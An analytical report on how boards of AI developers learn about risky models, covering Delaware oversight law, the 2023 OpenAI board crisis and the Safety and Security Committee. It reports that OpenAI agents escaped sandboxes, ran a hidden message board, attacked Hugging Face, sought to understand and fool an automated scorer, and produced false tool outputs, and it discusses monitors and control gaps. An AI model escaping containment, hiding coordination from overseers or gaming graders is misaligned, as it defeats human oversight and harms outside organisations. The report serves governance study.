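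If the safety group meets weekly, the committee monthly and the board quarterly, with no coordination between them, the total wait for meetings averages about nine weeks. At Anthropic's pace in late 2026, the company would probably have a newer internal model by then. Directors can meet sooner in an emergency, but only after someone recognises that there is one.

Each summary also leaves something out. The engineer might write that the model succeeded 3 times in 10, that it was an early version, and that she had only two days to test it. The safety group reports that the model has some hacking ability but is below the threshold. The board hears that no model has crossed a threshold. All three statements are true, but a director who hears only the last one won't know that another week of testing might have changed the answer.

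A director with technical expertise might ask how long the testers had, whether they had switched off the safeguards, and whether the company had a stronger model. Directors without that background may not know to ask these questions. If the committee has only one expert, the others may come to depend almost entirely on that person's judgement.

Executives can also stop a warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously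 and has internal channels for them.

The same article suggests that directors may not be able to rely on the chief executive for news about security. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

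OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law makes directors partly responsible for whether bad news reaches them. The duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued, and in 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it.

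Shareholders seldom got far with such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report serious problems. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court didn't think this was enough and let the lawsuit proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

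The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors let managers decide what to tell them. The court allowed both the claim that the directors had set up no real system for monitoring safety and the claim that they had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

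In both cases, shareholders had first used their right under Delaware law to inspect company records, and the gaps in the minutes became evidence. Legislators narrowed that right in 2025, but it still covers board minutes and the papers directors received. Inspection could become one of the better ways to find out when a developer's directors heard about a model, though only for shareholders with a proper reason to ask.

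The duty is still hard to enforce. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Shareholders complained that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. The judge said that committees were responsible for the subject, that poor reporting by a committee was not bad faith, and that the shareholders hadn't shown that the company had broken any law.

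That last point matters for AI developers, because having a dangerous model is not in itself illegal. California's SB 53 makes a claim somewhat easier by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A board with no way of learning whether the company was following its framework would look more like Blue Bell's. But if a board's safety committee met regularly and heard reassuring summaries, the board would probably be safe from such a lawsuit, even if the summaries left out the most important model.

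OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. PBC directors can delay a profitable model for the public's sake with less fear that shareholders will sue. But PBC status doesn't give directors more information, and they still have the ordinary duty to have a reporting system. Shareholders, but not members of the public, can sue if directors balance these interests badly, provided they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

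### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Directors can't hear about something their managers don't know, and in July 2026 OpenAI's managers didn't know that their own models had attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report describe how the news failed to reach the managers.

The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could all download software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found and answered notes like this, and agents began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet.

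Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Their advice is understandable, since people expect agents to attack systems during a hacking test.

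On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. The rebuild accidentally wiped the board, and agents had started a new one by 8 July, about two and a half days later.

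The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At that point, OpenAI's managers could not yet have told a director whether the company's models were responsible.

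An alarm on 19 July about a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own network, led to the answer. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting. It accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

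### What METR and Redwood investigated

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account. The three, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Recruiters persuaded other agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

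Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

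Wijk and colleagues think the models' main motive was to understand the scorer. Directors who relied on management would have received a somewhat different explanation, since OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models had been trying to obtain test solutions. The difference matters for deciding what to fix, because agents trying to deceive whoever checks their work are more worrying than agents looking up answers.

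The two accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found false tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, though these were all apparently small experiments. The two reports may be describing different records, but a director who had read both would have good reason to ask about the difference.

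The investigation can't explain why the warnings failed to reach senior people, because OpenAI excluded that question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Almost all their data came from that week, although the formal period began on 26 June. They did not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, or how the company ran its own investigation.

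The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but they returned twice and substantially revised their report after each return. A board that relied on the first version would have understood the attack much less well. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

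METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A board could commission such an investigation itself and choose the questions.

### When each company knew

The Hugging Face attack was not the only incident in 2026 that a developer discovered late. A blank cell in this table means no firm date is available.

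| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | From 12 May | Late May (one team) | 5 August, at a security conference |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (OpenAI notifies Australia) |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
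| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer | | 25 September |
| Google's test breach | | After the event | By late 2026 |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. It learned of the access at some point in August, so it was unaware for 44 to 74 of those days and aware but silent for the other 10 to 40. Better monitoring would shorten the first period. The second depends on decisions by managers, and directors can hold them to account for the delay. BOL News' *Open AI faces new scrutiny as rogue AI agents probe government websites* reports that the agent reached some non-public files, although Australian officials found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical information.

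Anthropic's case was different because its models didn't have to break out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, some as early as April. The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest test. DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed attacks by models that escaped their test environments, and that none of these companies knew at the time.

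Directors couldn't study every incident even if they heard about all of them. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough for the board, and it is safer if the board sets the criteria itself.

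### Replaying July with newer monitors

In July OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It has since widened their coverage and tried the expanded system on recorded activity from the attack. Business Today reports that in that test the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the system had been running during the attack, responders would have learned of the incident on about 9 July instead of 20 July.

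The replay is encouraging, but it was a favourable test because OpenAI had already studied this attack closely and used what it learned to make its monitoring better at recognising such behaviour. Business Today doesn't mention how many false alarms the new system raises, and people start to ignore a system that raises too many.

An incident in September was a fairer test because it was new. During training, a model used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This didn't prevent the model from reaching the internet, but OpenAI could investigate while the training run was in progress.

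In June, responders received an alert, identified the message board and let the test continue, so faster alerts would not have been enough. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts deals with that problem more directly. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Someone now has to justify continuing the activity, rather than justify stopping it as in June.

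The new procedures mostly concern security, safety and research staff. OpenAI says it will define which events staff must escalate and who can order a pause, but its published plan gives no deadline for telling directors.

### What directors knew, and when

OpenAI's 21 July announcement mentions regular briefings for the Safety and Security Committee on the company's new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. The committee therefore probably learned of the attack within a few days of 20 July, though OpenAI hasn't given a date.

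No public record shows whether any director had heard about the message board in May, the alarm on 27 June or the administrator-level break-in on 5 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, also found no evidence either way. It has asked OpenAI to disclose how the company kept the committee informed and how the committee responded. No public record gives the date when OpenAI's directors learned about the Australian portal, or when the boards of Anthropic, Google and Meta learned about their own companies' incidents.

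Boards rarely publish their minutes, so the silence doesn't prove that the directors were unaware of the earlier break-in. Either the committee knew about it and accepted the restart on 7 July anyway, which was poor judgement, or nobody told the committee, which means its reporting system failed.

### Five tests of a board

These tests can help an outsider judge whether a board really oversees a developer's most capable models.

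1. Does information reach the board independently of management? Good evidence would be staff who work for the board, evaluators who report to it directly, or a channel for employees that managers can't filter. A promise that executives will keep directors informed is much weaker. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit has dedicated staff for overseeing the company.

2. Does it arrive before the decision? Release is only one of the decisions that matter. A company also decides to start a training run, let staff use a model, and resume a test after an accident. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a board that reviewed models only before release would not have considered it at all.

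3. Can directors understand it? At least one of them needs to know how developers test models, and they need time and the freedom to hire their own advisers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps OpenAI here. But its members are part-time, and investigators who worked on the attack full-time had to correct their own early impressions.

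4. Can they stop the action? An outsider should check whether directors can give an order or only make a request, and whether this covers training and internal use as well as release. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an interview from November 2025, Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until the company had met certain conditions. The company must also be able to carry out an order quickly. After OpenAI connected its models to the attack, it took another five days to stop all use of the main one.

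5. Have they done so? In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release. He later testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. That is real evidence that the committee uses its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay that management would have chosen anyway reveals little about a board, so the best evidence would be one that management opposed.

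## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to take him back. The best evidence about what the directors knew comes from people who were there. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave her account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Several others testified in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. His lawyers chose questions to make the jury distrust Altman, although the witnesses answered under oath.

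### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them limited returns. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary.

OpenAI's investors couldn't replace directors who cost them money, as shareholders in an ordinary company can, because the nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors chose new directors themselves. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024), had no seat on the board. The directors owed their duty to the mission, which could in principle require them to hold back a profitable product or even let the company fail. They could dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote.

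By November 2023 the board had six directors, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it. Neither was likely to vote for Altman's dismissal, so dismissing him required the votes of all four other directors: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

In sworn pretrial testimony in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. The board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive throughout that time, but Sutskever had been waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several directors had left in quick succession.

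### What the outside directors heard

The best-supported complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the interview, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* partly transcribes. She said the same under oath in 2026. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner hadn't been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". McCauley also testified about the launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time who has close personal ties to Musk, spoke of the board's "extreme concern" over the release.

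OpenAI's outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because none of the three directors who worked at the company, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had told them. Those three presumably knew about the launch beforehand, so it is slightly too broad to say that "the board" didn't know. The outside directors missed a decision to release a product more than a technical breakthrough, since the technology behind ChatGPT was nearly a year old.

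Toner's other main complaint is that Altman several times gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. The examples that emerged at the trial all concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft committee that was supposed to review new models before release.

- Altman told directors that the committee had approved three variants of GPT-4 when it had approved only one, according to Courthouse News, which covered the former directors' testimony.
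- Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India before the committee had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as a red flag for the directors.
- Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the committee's review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no".

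The directors relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them whether a committee had approved one model or three. If the committee had sent its decisions straight to the board, directors could have discovered the discrepancy quickly, without having to judge Altman's honesty.

Toner also says Altman described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company but never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

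### Sutskever's memo

According to Toner, two executives told directors in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman and that he wasn't the right person to lead the company, and sent screenshots as evidence. Sutskever also wrote a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified to spending about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

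Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests, because most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, according to Sutskever's deposition. One part accused Altman of lying to her about a company lawyer's opinion on the safety committee, in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. This seems to be the incident Murati described at the trial. A director who had heard about it from both Sutskever and Murati would still have been relying on Murati's account alone.

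Sutskever had not asked the lawyer. When an attorney for OpenAI questioned him in the lawsuit, he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee's review, and that he hadn't thought to speak to the other people named in the memo. He had suggested in the memo that directors might talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

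The directors had a reason not to ask around. Toner says they were sure Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he heard about their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. But a board that can't investigate its chief executive without alerting him must either act on unchecked evidence or lose the chance to act. With its own staff or a routine right to see internal records, the board could have checked at least the claims about the safety committee without revealing why it was asking.

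Altman was trying to change the board at about the same time. In October, Toner co-wrote a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. According to trial testimony, he misrepresented McCauley's view by telling another director that she wanted Toner to leave. Sutskever objected to the paper too. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave the board.

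Her seat mattered because, if an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have been split three to three and could not have dismissed him.

### The reports about Q*

A letter reportedly warned OpenAI's board about Q*, the project that became o1. If that letter had led the directors to dismiss Altman, the dismissal would be the clearest known case of a board acting on undisclosed AI progress.

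Most of the evidence is against the claim that a technical advance led the board to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner denied such an advance had frightened the directors and said they had lost trust in Altman because of his dishonesty. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Sutskever was better placed than any other director to recognize a danger in Q*, but on the first page of his memo he complained about Altman's dishonesty and treatment of executives.

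The letter may still have existed. Even if it didn't influence the vote, it would be useful to know when the outside directors first heard about Q*, but nobody has published a date. Sutskever presumably knew early because of his job, but the launch of ChatGPT had already shown that the outside directors didn't necessarily hear what he knew.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Brockman resigned as president, and Murati became interim chief executive. According to another trial report in The Verge (Lopatto, 2026), Altman testified that he told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop.

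Over the weekend, the directors lost control of how staff understood the decision. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

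On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Many OpenAI employees threatened to join them. By then the directors had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return (Fortune, 2026).

On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner resigned from the board within two weeks, and McCauley and Sutskever also lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

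### What the directors could not control

The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they couldn't make employees work for that person. In a statement that Transformer reproduces, Taylor said more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. OpenAI's value depended on its researchers, so it could not have survived losing close to that many employees.

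The number of signatures is much weaker evidence that employees thought Altman was honest. Toner says employees heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction, and many feared what he would do to his critics if he stayed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever also signed, but he stood by his accusations in court more than two years later. Murati, whose screenshots had supported the case for dismissal, testified that OpenAI had been at risk of collapse.

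Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Employees who might have hesitated to quit could move together to a rich company that already worked with OpenAI's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed Altman publicly.

Investors' money also influenced the result. Some employees were about to make a lot of money in a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff, and Toner mentions this as one reason they didn't want the company to fall apart. Investors couldn't dismiss the directors, but the employees who had to keep the company running shared the investors' financial interest in Altman's return.

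The directors' only remaining option was to let the company fail. Sutskever recalls that when executives argued that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. She had a point, because the charity's purpose did not require the directors to preserve the business no matter what. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that moment.

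Letting OpenAI fail would also have achieved little. The researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no power over them. Toner says she and her colleagues didn't want the company to fall apart, so they couldn't convincingly threaten to let it fail.

### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies that he was dishonest, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer listed other people's accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

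Toner concedes that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but she and her colleagues lost trust in him because there were so many. Counting incidents is a reasonable way to detect a pattern that no single case proves, but it works less well when one person is the source of several, as was true of many incidents in Sutskever's memo. The directors also dismissed Altman without letting him answer.

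The new board appointed a special committee, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between him and the previous directors, and accepted that their public statement had accurately described their reasons for dismissing him. It also found that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever also called the process "rushed", blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters, and said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

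According to the summary, the directors "acted within" their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Both sides can therefore cite it in their favor. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it has no other choice. The summary doesn't settle whether Altman gave directors false information about the safety committee, the question that matters most for judging oversight. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI hadn't shown the report to employees or the public.

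Taylor answered Toner's interview by repeating that the dismissal hadn't been about product safety, but he did not address her specific examples. His answer doesn't contradict her, because she was claiming that the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, not that they thought a particular product was dangerous.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't establish who was right about Altman's honesty. The testimony is still more useful than anything outsiders had in 2023, because people who had complained privately, or played down their complaints afterwards, had to answer under oath.

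### Information and power

On the five tests of board oversight, OpenAI's directors did badly at getting information but unusually well at using what they had. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". Sutskever and Murati gave the board independent warnings only after deciding to take a personal risk, nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch. An anonymous hotline like the one the new board created in March 2024 might have brought such warnings sooner.

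Some information also reached the board too late to act on. The outside directors learned about a launch from Twitter, so they couldn't have questioned or delayed it. Colleagues didn't tell the directors enough, which was probably a bigger problem than any lack of expertise. Sutskever was one of the best-known scientists in the field and Toner worked on AI policy, so both could understand what they heard.

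The result on the tests of power is more complicated. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and used it against strong opposition, which few boards ever do, but they could not make the decision last. Better information would have helped somewhat, because directors who had checked the accusations could have given employees a reason to accept the dismissal, instead of the one vague sentence they gave the public. In November 2026, Toner said she would "of course" dismiss Altman again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

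Even if the directors had documented their case perfectly, staff could still have gone to Microsoft, and many would have lost money by staying at a failing company. Dismissing a popular chief executive was also about the hardest decision the directors could have asked employees to accept. A demand to delay one model until the safety committee had approved it would have harmed employees much less and given them little reason to resign. But to make that demand in time, the directors would have needed to know that the model was about to launch.

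## OpenAI's Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a group of directors whose job includes hearing about a model before it launches. It can delay a release without having to dismiss anyone. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory panel that included the chief executive.

### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it had begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including Pachocki and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee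 could only make recommendations to the full board, and had 90 days to produce the first set.

Acting on those recommendations, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee under Zico Kolter. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the other employees left. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns. Executives would brief the committee on the tests of each major model, and it would have regular contact with safety and security staff.

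The committee's first known review was of o1. The committee looked at the model's launch criteria and safety test results. OpenAI had an early version of o1 before the committee existed.

### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Both agreed in late October 2025 not to object to the revised plan. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

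The Foundation owns a minority of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. It controls the company through special voting shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

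| Subject | What the Foundation or the SSC can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Appoint and remove them | Only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares |
| The company's structure | Veto a sale, a change of mission or most new voting shares | Some shares are exempt |
| Safety and security | Approve the company's actions, under a contract | OpenAI hasn't published the contract |
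| Releases | Require safeguards or halt a release, even of a model within OpenAI's risk thresholds | Does not name training or internal use |
| Information | The SSC's chair attends all company board and committee meetings and receives what the directors receive | Depends on what managers tell the directors |
| Staff and technology | Use the company's research, models and employees free of charge | Only what the Foundation reasonably needs |

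The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It does not use that word for the power to remove them, so someone else may be able to remove them too.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance those interests against others. A director who voted to release a dangerous model for the revenue would violate the company's charter, though that motive would be hard to prove.

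The power to halt a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. To stop a training run or a test, the SSC would have to rely on its broader right to require safeguards and approve actions "relating to safety and security". That phrase could easily cover a hacking test with the safeguards switched off, but OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. It has also published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

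Kolter's information rights are limited to what the company's directors receive, so if managers don't tell the directors about a break-in, they don't have to tell him either. The memorandum also sets no deadline for telling the committee about an incident. The clause on staff and technology is more promising, because if the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee's members could reasonably use this clause to ask for a list of every model in internal use and a researcher to explain it.

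Most formal notices go to the attorneys general. The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. It must also notify him before materially changing the SSC's authority. Senior managers must be available to his office every quarter and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year, but OpenAI does not have to notify him of a new model.

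Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The main gain was therefore permanence. OpenAI's board had created the committee's authority by resolution and could have withdrawn it the same way, but now it would have to tell Bonta first.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

In September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The power to dismiss the company's directors therefore lay mostly with those same directors. To block a risky plan they had approved as company directors, they would have to overrule themselves as Foundation directors. They must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

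One advantage of the overlap between the two boards is that news that reaches the company's board reaches nearly all of the Foundation's directors at the same time. But if managers give the company's board a misleading summary, few of the Foundation's directors will have heard anything different.

David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon joined both boards in July 2026. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, links their arrival to a possible share listing. Vince chairs the audit committee. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets the requirement if independence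 only means not being an employee.

A listing would also bring in many new shareholders with an interest in faster releases, though they could not appoint directors while the Foundation keeps its current rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the SSC's contract, would remain in force after the listing.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The seat was still empty in September, but OpenAI has since appointed Paul Christiano. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joins the SSC and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He has tested frontier models for the US government at CAISI. If the other members have stayed, two of the committee's five members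 now have no seat on the company's board.

Read strictly, the Californian memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't qualify. Delaware asks only for two directors who aren't on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. It would be odd for California to object to a newcomer, who is probably more independent than a director who gave up a seat on the company's board.

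Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote in the announcement of his appointment, he will recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The footnote doesn't restrict his work on the SSC. The arrangement prevents him from judging OpenAI for the government while serving as one of its directors, and should also keep him away from rivals' unreleased models. However, CAISI loses one of its experts for the work he knows best.

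### Safety cases, the advisory group and the SSC

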